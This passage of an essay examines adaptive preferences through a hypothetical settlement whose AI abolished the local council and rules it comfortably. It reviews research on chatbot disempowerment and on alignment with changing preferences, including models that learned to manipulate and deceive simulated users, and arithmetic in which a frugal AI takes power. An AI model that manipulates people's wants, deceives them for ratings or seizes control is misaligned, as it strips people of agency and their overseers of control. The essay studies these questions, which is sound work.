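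Seeing other people do something can make it seem possible. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable seller in Ahmedabad who made videos with SEWA, an organization of self-employed women. Datania said in 1992 that when poor women watched others like themselves working as health workers, they concluded they could learn to do it too. This is one participant's account rather than a measured effect, but it suggests that some low aspirations come from not knowing anyone who has done better. The same may be true in the settlement, where nobody under thirty has ever seen a neighbour help to govern it.

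In *Agency goals, adaptation and capability sets* (2009), Burchardt examined the educational and occupational aspirations of young people in the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in that year. Robeyns reports that Burchardt found the aspirations of those who could state goals were "conditioned by their socio-economic background and experience". Among sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to continue in full-time education, the choice to do so depended heavily on past deprivation and experience of inequality.

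Sen pointed out that people have goals besides their own well-being, so one might measure disadvantage by whether people achieve their goals instead of by how satisfied they are. Burchardt objected that this measure has the same fault as utility, because a girl who never aimed at university has not failed to achieve any goal when she leaves school. Burchardt therefore thinks we should look at the options people had when they formed their goals as well as the options they have when they pursue them. The twenty-year-old in the settlement may be achieving all her goals, but she formed them all after the AI had abolished the council.

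Systematic differences between social groups are hard to dismiss as individual taste, and Burchardt considers them an injustice. But they do not show that each early school-leaver had stopped wanting more. A sixteen-year-old might leave because his family needed his wages, or because he correctly judged that his qualifications would not get him the jobs they got others. He may have been able to stay on, but only by giving up more than a classmate would. Khader warns that outsiders often mistake such constraints and trade-offs for a defect in someone's desires.

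In 2009, David Clark (not the Clark of the German study) reviewed research on adaptation in developing countries. He concluded, in a passage Robeyns quotes, that the evidence gave the idea only "limited support" and was sometimes hard to interpret.

The support is limited partly because the test is contentment. The German survey would have missed a poor man who had given up hope of a better job but was still unhappy. Burchardt's school-leavers may have been miserable both at school and at work. On this evidence, people's aspirations and choices depend a good deal on what they have grown up with, but it is much less clear that deprivation makes them content.

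### Handing decisions to an AI

People also give up control voluntarily, one decision at a time, and AI assistants have made this easy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they were studying their own company's product.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her without her noticing into thinking that economic needs should override protecting nature, or write a public comment for her that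 does not express her position.

This is different from the disempowerment of the settlement. Under this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it. A resident who knows that the AI decides everything, and who values gardens and asks for them, would also count as empowered.

Conversations rarely reveal what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They counted this potential as severe if, for example, someone systematically left moral judgements to the assistant. They separately looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. Language models classified the conversations, and on a test set more than 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

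To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of positive ratings for such conversations with the average for the whole set. The table combines results from both sets.

| What is distorted | Severe potential (share of the 1.5 million) | Signs of actual distortion (share of the 1.5 million) | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs of actual distortion |
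|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases were therefore rare. But at a rate of 0.076%, a hundred million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Cases were also more common where people's values matter most. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

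In many of the conversations about relationships, the assistant wrote complete messages to partners, relatives or people the user was dating, and the user appeared to send them unchanged. Some users came back to say they immediately regretted it, or that the message wasn't really them. It makes sense that people rated such conversations badly, though having someone else write the message is a relief until something goes wrong.

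But the low ratings don't show that people usually notice when an assistant has led them away from their values. The researchers could often identify these cases only because the user expressed regret, and someone who regrets a conversation is likely to rate it badly. They would have missed a user who sent an out-of-character message and never thought about it again. For distorted beliefs, by contrast, the signs included adopting a false belief and acting on it, whether or not the user regretted it. Most of those users went on believing what the assistant had confirmed, and their approval stayed above average.

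The higher approval of conversations with disempowering potential may show that people are coming to like having an AI decide things for them, or it may reflect what Sharma and colleagues call "a robust human desire to defer". They do not regard deference as harmful in itself. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone else's authority. A man who asks Claude to write to his landlord may have hated writing such letters for thirty years. If so, Claude has given him something he already wanted, and his preference has not adapted.

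To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how much people wanted to decide for themselves before they started using an assistant, then follow them over time. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time. The ratings covered whole conversations and came only from users who chose to give them. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that asked them to make the decision themselves. The results also come from one company's assistant, and users of other assistants may behave differently.

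They did find that moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate rose even within conversations about relationships and other sensitive subjects, so more discussion of those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the rise need not mean that anyone had become more dependent. People may have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models improved, for instance, users would have had fewer plain failures to complain about, so personal conversations would have made up more of the rated conversations.

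Users came closest to losing control over everyday life in 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on the assistant. Some asked it whether to shower or eat first, or became distressed as they neared a message limit. In about a quarter of these conversations, the user had no working support from other people. Relying on an AI might have caused this lack of support, but people who are already alone and unable to cope also have more reason to rely on one.

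Randomized trials are better at separating cause from effect. Sharma and colleagues mention two from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which studied the psychological effects of using AI over a sustained period. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. According to the title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper, people also readily follow an AI's personal advice. People may therefore let an AI guide what they do without feeling any better for it. This is another case where people's choices don't match what satisfies them.

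People's approval also affects how assistants are trained, because developers partly use preference models, which predict which of several answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts they had designed to draw out disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering ones much. The model did not favor disempowering answers as strongly as users' own ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably penalize them either.

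### A whole population without a say

None of these researchers studied a population that had lost political control. The Germans who became poor could still vote, and the women in Andhra Pradesh had a local government to protest to. Claude's users could close the window and write their own letters. We therefore can't predict from the flat line in the German data that the settlers will mind forever, or from the widows' answers that they won't.

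Some differences suggest that the settlers would adapt more easily than the Germans did. Someone who can't pay her rent is reminded of her poverty every month, but a comfortable person may go for weeks without noticing that she has no vote. People who become poor can also see what they are missing, because they live among others who have not become poor, whereas everyone in the settlement lost the council at once. If people fail to adapt to losing occupational status because they mind ranking below their colleagues, a loss that everybody shares might hurt less.

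But the German results could also support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps people mind losing status because they dislike having others decide things for them. If so, it would be little comfort to the settlers that the AI decides for their neighbours too. We can't tell from a change in occupation whether people mind losing rank or losing control, because a person who moves to a lower-status job usually loses both.

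In a better study, researchers would have asked the settlers every year, starting before the takeover and continuing after it, how satisfied they were, what they hoped for and whether they took part in running the place. If satisfaction had fallen and recovered while the number of people asking for a vote stayed the same, we would know that people had become happier again without giving up on having a say. If fewer people had asked for a vote as satisfaction recovered, we would have better reason to suspect adaptation, though some might have stopped asking while still wanting one.

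Even that study would work only for the older residents. The twenty-year-old has never lived under a council, so she has no earlier answers to compare with her present ones. Researchers would have to compare her with young people in a town that still governs itself, which would be impossible if the AI had taken over every town.

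## What happens if an AI gives people whatever they now want?

An AI that served people's present wants would read the settlement's yearly forms and build gardens, without needing to compare the settlement with a town that still governs itself. Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want, starts from a similar idea. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), approaches based on human preferences dominate the field's theory and practice, although even their supporters admit that changing preferences are a problem for these approaches.

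### Preferences as a target

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) lists six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behavior reveals, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her objective interests, or moral values. Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, thinks revealed preferences are a poor choice. People want things that harm them, as addicts do. They also have preferences about how other people should live, and some of these are malicious. Finally, he follows Sen in arguing that preferences adapt, so someone who has had few opportunities may wrongly believe that what she has is all she is entitled to hope for. An AI that responded to her preferences could be acting on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

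Suppose one boy in the settlement grew up in a family that used to run the council, and his neighbour grew up in one that nobody ever listened to. The first asks the AI for a workshop and a printing press, and the second asks for tomatoes. If the AI gives each of them exactly what he asks for, both are satisfied, but the old inequality continues.

An AI could instead work out what people would want if they were well informed. This would help the person who wrongly believes she is entitled to nothing more. It would do less for the old campaigner, who knows how a council works but has stopped caring about it. Gabriel notes that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal. He has harmful goals in mind, but the point also applies to modest ones.

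He offers no evidence of his own that people adapt, and the available evidence supports his claims about people's aspirations better than his claims about their contentment.

### Making wants easier to satisfy

Gabriel was writing about preferences that people's circumstances have already shaped. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that an AI might itself gradually mold a person's preferences "in directions that make them easier to satisfy". If designers score an AI on how well the world matches what people want, it can raise its score by improving the world or by changing what people want. Russell compares changing people's preferences in this way to how culture and propaganda make people more compliant with whoever already holds power.

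Stuart Russell's usual example is social media. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that algorithms trained to maximize clicks push people's preferences towards extremes, because people with extreme views click more predictably. This is his interpretation, and it is hard to test from outside the companies. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomized study in which people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarized and reported greater well-being. That suggests the platform was affecting people's views, but not that its algorithm made them more extreme so that their clicks would be easier to predict.

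Russell proposes building machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those are. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, such a machine would generally defer to people, let them switch it off, and take "empowering" actions that give them more options, even if it knew nothing about their preferences. An AI like this would have had a reason to keep the settlement's council open. But it learns what people want from their behavior, and after reading a generation of requests for gardens it would be much less uncertain. Russell lists the incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy as an unsolved problem. He also leaves open whether the machine should help the person in 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two.

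### A model of changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. AI researchers usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process, in which the AI observes the state of the world, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. The AI tries to maximize its total reward, and the rule that assigns rewards never changes.

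Carroll and colleagues let that rule change with the person's frame of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *Θ*, the frames of mind the person could be in, each written *θ*
- *A*, the actions the AI can take
- *T*, a rule that gives the chances of each next state and next frame of mind, depending on the present ones and on the AI's action
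- *R*, a set of reward functions, one for each frame of mind, which score what the AI does as a person in that frame of mind would score it

Because the AI's action can affect the next frame of mind, it can change the standard by which the person will judge it.

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then stops, he returns to his natural frame of mind. He rates the AI's actions as follows.

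| Bob's frame of mind | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural frame of mind, Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the AI to always show it to him, even if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy were, the AI could follow it without deciding which of Bob's conflicting preferences to follow.

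Suppose the AI tries to maximize the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 and then 100, for a total of 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. An AI that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his later approval outweighs his initial hatred of it.

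Most people would object to this. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She rates the nudge −100 while she is tired and 100 once she is energized. Many people would think the AI should nudge her. Because the numbers are the same, no general formula for combining the ratings can lead the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers will often be unable to measure everything that matters, so real systems may well learn the same numbers for both. Deciding whether the AI should act therefore requires some reason beyond the ratings to trust one of the person's frames of mind over the other.

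### Earlier and later preferences

The designers of an AI have to decide which of a person's ratings to add up. Suppose it takes three actions, *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂, while her frame of mind changes from *θ*₀ at the start to *θ*₃ at the end. If *R*(*θ*, *a*) is the rating she gives an action in a given frame of mind, three obvious totals are:

- real-time: *R*(*θ*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*θ*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*θ*₂, *a*₂)
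- final: *R*(*θ*₃, *a*₀) + *R*(*θ*₃, *a*₁) + *R*(*θ*₃, *a*₂)
- initial: *R*(*θ*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*θ*₀, *a*₁) + *R*(*θ*₀, *a*₂)

Carroll and colleagues think the real-time total, the one that went wrong for Bob, resembles what recommendation systems maximize when trained on clicks. They also prove a more general result for cases with two frames of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. In these cases, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it can earn higher average ratings afterward than it ever could before.

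The final total gives the AI even more freedom because it ignores any earlier objections. An AI maximizing it would convert Bob even if it could act only once, since Bob would rate the conversion at 100 afterward but would rate being left alone at only 10 if he stayed unconverted. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it, which may lead chatbots to flatter them.

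The initial total seems safer because an AI that has to satisfy the wants people had at the start appears to gain nothing by changing them. This works for Bob if he starts in his natural frame of mind. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

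Lock-in matters especially for adaptive preferences because the "initial" wants are just whatever people wanted when someone first measured them. If the AI had surveyed the settlement before it took power, this rule would have committed it to keeping the council. If it first surveys the settlement today, the rule commits it to the gardens, whatever people later come to want. If some younger residents then started reading the old minutes and holding debates, the AI would have a reason to distract them, since by today's standards an interest in politics could only lead people away from what they want.

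An AI that serves someone's initial wants may still change those wants. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. His AI assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because he would have approved at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. The table gives the result of each for Bob if he starts in his natural frame of mind and the AI has more than two steps.

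| Notion of alignment | How it judges the AI | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's wants at each moment | Converts him | Can reward changing people so that they give higher ratings |
| Final reward | By her wants at the end | Converts him | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | By her wants at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever she starts with |
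| Natural shifts reward | By the wants she would have had at each moment without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping her improve on those wants, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her wants at each moment, but her wants must develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By her present wants, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses long-term harm and makes the AI less capable |
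| Privileged reward | By one set of wants that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set they choose | Requires the designers to choose |
| ParetoUD | By every set of wants she could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Under the last notion, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, an AI may follow a policy only if the person, in each of her possible frames of mind, would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that can't be made better by the standards of one frame of mind without becoming worse by those of another. This protects Bob, but it also prevents the AI from nudging Diana.

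So every notion either allows the AI to influence people in ways they might reasonably object to or risks leaving it with very little that it may do. Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples to show only that each notion can fail, not how often it would. People help friends whose wants are changing without any agreed theory of how to do it, and Carroll and colleagues are moderately hopeful that an AI might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

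### Manipulation, noise and limits on influence

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such incentives change what AI systems do. They trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. The users were simulated, and tricking someone into a good rating is easier than permanently changing what she wants. Still, real Claude users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that could have disempowered them.

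To respond to changes in what people want, an AI would also have to recognize those changes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked roughly 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to have started considering fewer factors, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. If a resident of the settlement asks for a vote one year and not the next, the AI can't assume that she has adapted, because she may just have been tired when she filled in the form.

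What people want also depends on what others want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this line of work from one user to a whole population, examining how closely an AI should follow current values when conditions change and people differ in their views and social connections. In the settlement, the twenty-year-old presumably learned from her neighbours not to care about politics, and they may have learned it from each other.

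Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice. They argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should set limits on that influence. One limit is that the AI should not cause too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, sense of who she is and values. Another is that when she looks back at the end, she should not wish things had gone some other way that was readily available.

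These limits would do little for the settlers who have adapted. The old campaigner no longer feels conflicted about the council, and she looks back without regret because she judges the past by the wants she has now. The resigned resident, who still wants a vote, would fail both tests, so the AI would have more reason to worry about her than about someone who had given up more completely. Kanwal and Tran also want AI to influence people without manipulating them, leave them with accurate beliefs, and empower them when it is uncertain what they want. Of these requirements, empowering people seems most likely to save a council.

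*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise contrasts satisfying a preference that an AI has induced with flourishing through a commitment that the person understands, endorses on reflection and can revise. It warns that an AI could act on someone's stated goal while gradually making her less able to change it. The settlers may be in that position, because they cannot try the alternative.

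### The settlement in numbers

An example with invented numbers can show how much depends on whose wants the AI counts. Suppose residents rate each year under the AI's comfortable rule, or custody, and each year of self-government. A resident who has adapted to custody rates a year of it 8 and a year of self-government 4. One who has not adapted rates them 2 and 10. The AI is planning for the next twenty years. If it restores the council, adapted residents will keep rating self-government 4 for two years, until they have readjusted, and will then rate it 10.

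| Whose ratings the AI counts | Custody | Self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Present wants, held fixed | 20 × 8 = 160 | 20 × 4 = 80 |
| Unadapted wants, held fixed | 20 × 2 = 40 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Satisfaction as people live through it | 20 × 8 = 160 | (2 × 4) + (18 × 10) = 188 |

Custody is twice as good as self-government if the AI judges by what the residents want now, but only a fifth as good if it judges by what they would want had they not adapted. If the AI instead adds up how satisfied people would actually be each year, self-government scores 28 points higher.

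That last result depends on how far ahead the AI looks. After *n* years, where *n* is at least two, custody has earned 8*n* points and self-government 8 + 10(*n* − 2), so the two are equal at six years. An AI that planned five years ahead would keep power, and one that planned ten years ahead would give it back. If the AI tried to be fair by reopening the council for a two-year trial, self-government would score 8 points against custody's 16 and look like a failure, even though people would have started to prefer it just as the trial ended.

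Having the AI count satisfaction as people live through it and look far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the same rule led it to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In both cases, the AI accepts some dissatisfaction now because people will give higher ratings once it has changed them. The case for the council under this rule also weakens as people adapt more thoroughly. If the residents had come to love custody and rated it at 10, custody would score 200 points over twenty years, and the AI would keep power.

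ParetoUD would not settle the matter either, because it compares each option with the AI doing nothing. If doing nothing means continuing to run the settlement as it does now, restoring the council fails the test, because it scores 80 by people's adapted wants while custody scores 160. If doing nothing means leaving people to govern themselves, custody fails, because it scores 40 by their unadapted wants while the council scores 200. The rule therefore favors whichever arrangement the designers treated as the starting point.

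The example proves only that the instruction to give people what they want is incomplete. An AI could follow it sincerely, with perfect information, and still have to choose between opposite policies. The example doesn't show that real people would adapt this much or readjust this quickly. If readjusting took more than about six years and eight months, custody would score higher over twenty years even on satisfaction as lived. Younger residents, who have never had a council, might take that long or never come to value one. The council might also govern badly, and people could then rate it well below 10 even after readjusting.

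Using the totals also requires assuming that ratings can be added over time, and that a point means the same to someone who has adapted as to someone who has not. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. An adapted resident might call a year an 8 because she no longer remembers what a 10 was like. Comparing 188 with 160 would then be meaningless, although each of the first two rows of the table would still make sense by itself.

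### The cheapest wants to serve

So far the AI has ignored the resources it would lose under each arrangement. Suppose custody takes 1 unit of its resources a year, while self-government takes 10 because a real council would sometimes block the AI's own projects. Over twenty years, custody gives people 160 points of satisfaction for 20 units, or 8 points per unit, while self-government gives them 188 points for 200 units, or 0.94 points per unit.

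An AI with ample resources for people could ignore this and choose whichever option satisfied them more, but a pseudokind AI sets aside only a little for them. Suppose it rules a hundred such settlements and has 100 units a year for all of them. It could provide custody in every settlement, or self-government in ten and nothing in the other ninety. The scores of one typical resident from each settlement add up to 16,000 points under the first option and 1,880 under the second, if the neglected settlements count as zero. The AI would choose custody everywhere, even though it would have preferred self-government everywhere if it had set aside 1,000 units a year.

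Unlike in Russell's worry, the AI here doesn't have to change anyone's preferences, only notice which of their wants take few resources to satisfy. If the council used less than about 1.2 units of the AI's resources a year, self-government would give more satisfaction per unit than custody, and even a very thrifty AI would restore it.

The same arithmetic could have led the AI to take power. Suppose that before the takeover everyone rated self-government at 10 and custody at 2, and that people would take two years to adapt to custody, after which they would rate it at 8. Over twenty years, custody would earn (2 × 2) + (18 × 8) = 148 points, compared with 200 for self-government. But custody would earn 7.4 points per unit of resources, and self-government only 1.

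Even if people never adapted, custody would still earn 2 points per unit, twice as much as self-government. An AI with so little to spend on people would therefore take power from them whether or not they adapted. Without adaptation, the yearly forms would be full of complaints, whereas people who adapted would soon rate the AI's rule at 8.

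## Are comfortable people without power deprived of anything?

A resident who rates her life under the AI's rule at 8 out of 10 may be right. She eats well, is healthy, has friends, and no longer thinks about the council. Unlike the hungry and beaten people in Sen's examples, she lacks nothing an outsider could identify except power.

Many of the older examples also concern people who were still suffering. Breakey argues that Vasanti, the woman in the abusive marriage, was resigned to the abuse and never came to prefer it. A philosopher who cares only about pleasure or preferences can therefore agree that Vasanti was badly off. But they would find little to object to in the life of the contented resident, who isn't in pain or putting up with anything.

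### Practical reason and control

Nussbaum would say that the resident is deprived whether or not she minds. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that a government should secure for every citizen up to some threshold, and argues that human dignity requires them. One is practical reason, the capability to form an idea of a good life and plan one's own life by it. Another is control over one's political and material environment, which includes being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, to own property, and to seek work on equal terms with others.

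The resident can exercise some practical reason, since she can ask herself what matters to her and arrange her days around roses, friends and the violin. But she can't plan for anything that the AI decides, such as what her children learn at school, and she has no political control. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) interpret Nussbaum as holding that nobody can remove a central capability from the list without violating human dignity, so more music would not make up for the missing vote. They also quote her remark that a society which overrides these liberties gives its members "a merely animal level of satisfaction", though this seems an implausible description of people who play string quartets.

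Ratti and Graves add that it isn't clear where Nussbaum's threshold lies, which matters a good deal for political control. A voter in a large democracy has one vote among millions and may never change a result, while a settler fills in a form that the AI reads carefully and often acts on. If the voter is above the threshold, why is the settler below it? One answer is that the AI can ignore the forms whenever it likes, whereas a government that loses an election has to leave.

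### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, develops that answer into a theory of freedom. His republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party, takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he explains that being free meant having no "boss", and that the Romans illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. He is still a slave even if he can do as he likes every day of his life.

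Pettit first defines domination over a single choice. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a choice when it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She can speak only because the employer is willing to let her. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects people's basic liberties, which are the choices that are important for flourishing in their society, such as managing their own affairs, associating with others and moving house.

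The AI has never stopped anyone in the settlement from moving house. But it could, and no court or council could prevent it, so by Pettit's definition it dominates everyone there. He counts a system as an agent if it represents its circumstances and uses those representations to achieve a goal reliably as circumstances vary, and the AI would easily qualify. The residents are dominated even if they are content. In his view, people are secure enough when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A resident may feel no fear when she chats with the AI, but she has good reason to. She is dominated even if she doesn't know about its power, just as someone who finds out years later that another person could have interfered in her basic liberties learns that she was less free than she thought.

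Pettit is replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the real complaint against masters is that they make other people their inferiors. In Kolodny's view, only a natural person can be another person's superior, and ranking an individual below a collective body such as a state is a category mistake. If ranking people below an AI is the same mistake, the settlers are nobody's inferiors, and their town may be one of the most equal in history. Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable, but he considers inferiority the more obvious wrong.

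He also objects that Pettit's theory makes domination inescapable, because any group of people could band together against anyone. Pettit replies that an agent that already has the power to dominate is different from one that might come to exist. That reply seems right, at least for the settlement, where the AI can already cut off the resident's food, while her neighbours would first have to form a mob.

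The argument shows that the residents are unfree in one important sense, but someone could accept every step and still deny that this makes them worse off. Reopening the council would not necessarily free them either, since Pettit says that a council with the power to discriminate against the residents of one district would dominate them.

### Cutting off the leg

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argues in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that freedom is more than the ability to do what one wishes. Otherwise, a person could become free by getting rid of her wishes, and a tyrant who conditioned his subjects to lose theirs would have liberated them. Berlin thinks such a tyrant would have created "the very antithesis of political freedom". By this reasoning, a settler may be unfree even if nothing she wants to do is forbidden. Berlin calls the doctrine that people can free themselves by giving up desires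 a sublime form of sour grapes, and he compares it to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. The pain stops, and the patient won't miss the leg if he trains himself to want nothing that requires it.

So people's freedom has to include options they don't want, and the settlers can't have become freer by losing interest in the council. But this doesn't show that losing the council made them less free. Berlin is discussing negative liberty here, the area within which nobody interferes with a person, and he says that a "liberal-minded despot" could leave his subjects a great deal of it. Who governs people is a separate question from how much the government interferes with them, and the AI interferes very little.

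Berlin treats the wish to govern oneself, or at least to share in governing, as a separate desire, which may be just as deep and is perhaps older. Pettit would deny that liberty held only by a despot's permission is liberty at all. Berlin's objection concerns freedom, not happiness. He allows that self-denial can bring serenity and spiritual strength, and the man without a leg may be perfectly cheerful.

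### When contentment is enough

Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Desire-satisfaction theorists think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On either view, the contented resident lacks nothing by not having a vote, unless a vote would make her happier or get her more of what she wants. She might still be missing something else, since a life rated 8 out of 10 could perhaps be better, but political power would have no special importance.

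Critics of these views have to say that power is good for her even though she doesn't want it, wouldn't enjoy it and will never miss it. That is a strong claim, especially since people have disagreed so much about what makes a life good. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) remark in *Gradual Disempowerment* that for most of history many cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individuality and freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They worry about humans losing influence, so they have no reason to exaggerate the point.

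But these views also have consequences that many people would dislike. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes a simulation in which agents repeatedly choose among four actions that would all be equally rewarding in the long run. The rewards drift at random, and an AI suggests the best action at each step. Each suggestion also makes that action slightly more valuable, with an effect 1/200 as strong as the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the agents come to choose the same action nearly every time, and they earn much more reward than they would have without the AI. If reward is all that matters, they are better off with one choice than with four. The simulation is very simple and doesn't show that real people would end up this way.

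A commenter on that work replied that wanting to choose between good options is a human value, so an AI that learned human values would protect people's choices. One of the researchers answered that human values are flexible, so agency has to count separately. Both have a point, but an AI that kept the settlement's council only because people wanted it would have no reason to keep it once they adapted and stopped wanting it.

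A hedonist can also think the AI wronged people by taking power, even if it left them no worse off. Berlin quotes Kant's complaint that "nobody may compel me to be happy in his own way", which is an objection to how a ruler treats people, however happy they become.

### The Stoic defence

Stoics would go further and praise the resident for no longer wanting a vote. Breakey quotes the Stoic Epictetus, who held that anyone with the power to give or take away what you want is your master, so to be free you should want nothing that depends on others. On this view, which reverses the republican argument, the resident has freed herself from the AI in that respect, while the neighbour who still longs for a vote has given the AI a way to hurt him.

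Breakey adds more ordinary reasons for fitting desires to circumstances. People who want what they can't get worry beforehand, are disappointed when they fail, and spend effort they could have used elsewhere. The wanting itself can also be unpleasant. Breakey also argues that human goods must relate to human capacities. Nussbaum agrees that a child who longs to fly is better off getting over it, and nobody thinks an adult who can't fly is deprived. Governing may seem like flying once AIs are far better at it than people, but people in the settlement governed themselves a generation ago, and they stopped because the AI took over, not because of any limit to human nature.

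The resident is also a poor Stoic. She has given up wanting a vote, but she still wants food, medicine and a long life for her children, and the AI controls all of these. By Epictetus's standard, it is still her master, and to escape she would have to stop caring about her children's health. Berlin observes that if people keep destroying whatever makes them vulnerable, the logical end is suicide. He also suggests that Stoicism may have appealed to the Greeks because their independent democracies had fallen to Macedonian autocracy. If so, there is reason to ask whether the Stoics were describing the best life or only the best one left to them, though this origin wouldn't make Stoicism false.

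Breakey defends adaptation but sees a hint that it has limits. Powerless people often become resigned instead of adapting, so he suggests that everyone may need control over some part of life. This is weak evidence about the settlement, where people ask for gardens every year and get them, because small successes like these may be enough to keep comfortable people from feeling helpless.

### People who never vote

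Many people who have political power don't use it. About a third of eligible Americans did not vote in the 2024 presidential election, and turnout in local elections is usually much lower. If having a say in government were a large part of a good life, we might expect more people to vote when it takes only an hour in line.

Capability theorists reply that non-voters still have the capability to vote, just as someone who is fasting could eat, unlike someone who is starving (a standard example that Ratti and Graves repeat). The example favors their reply a little too much, because almost everyone who fasts will want food again soon, while some people never want to vote. For them, the option to vote may be worth very little in itself.

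Non-voters also benefit from other people's votes. A politician who ruins the schools has to worry about the parents who vote and the non-voters who might start. In the settlement nobody votes, so nobody has this protection.

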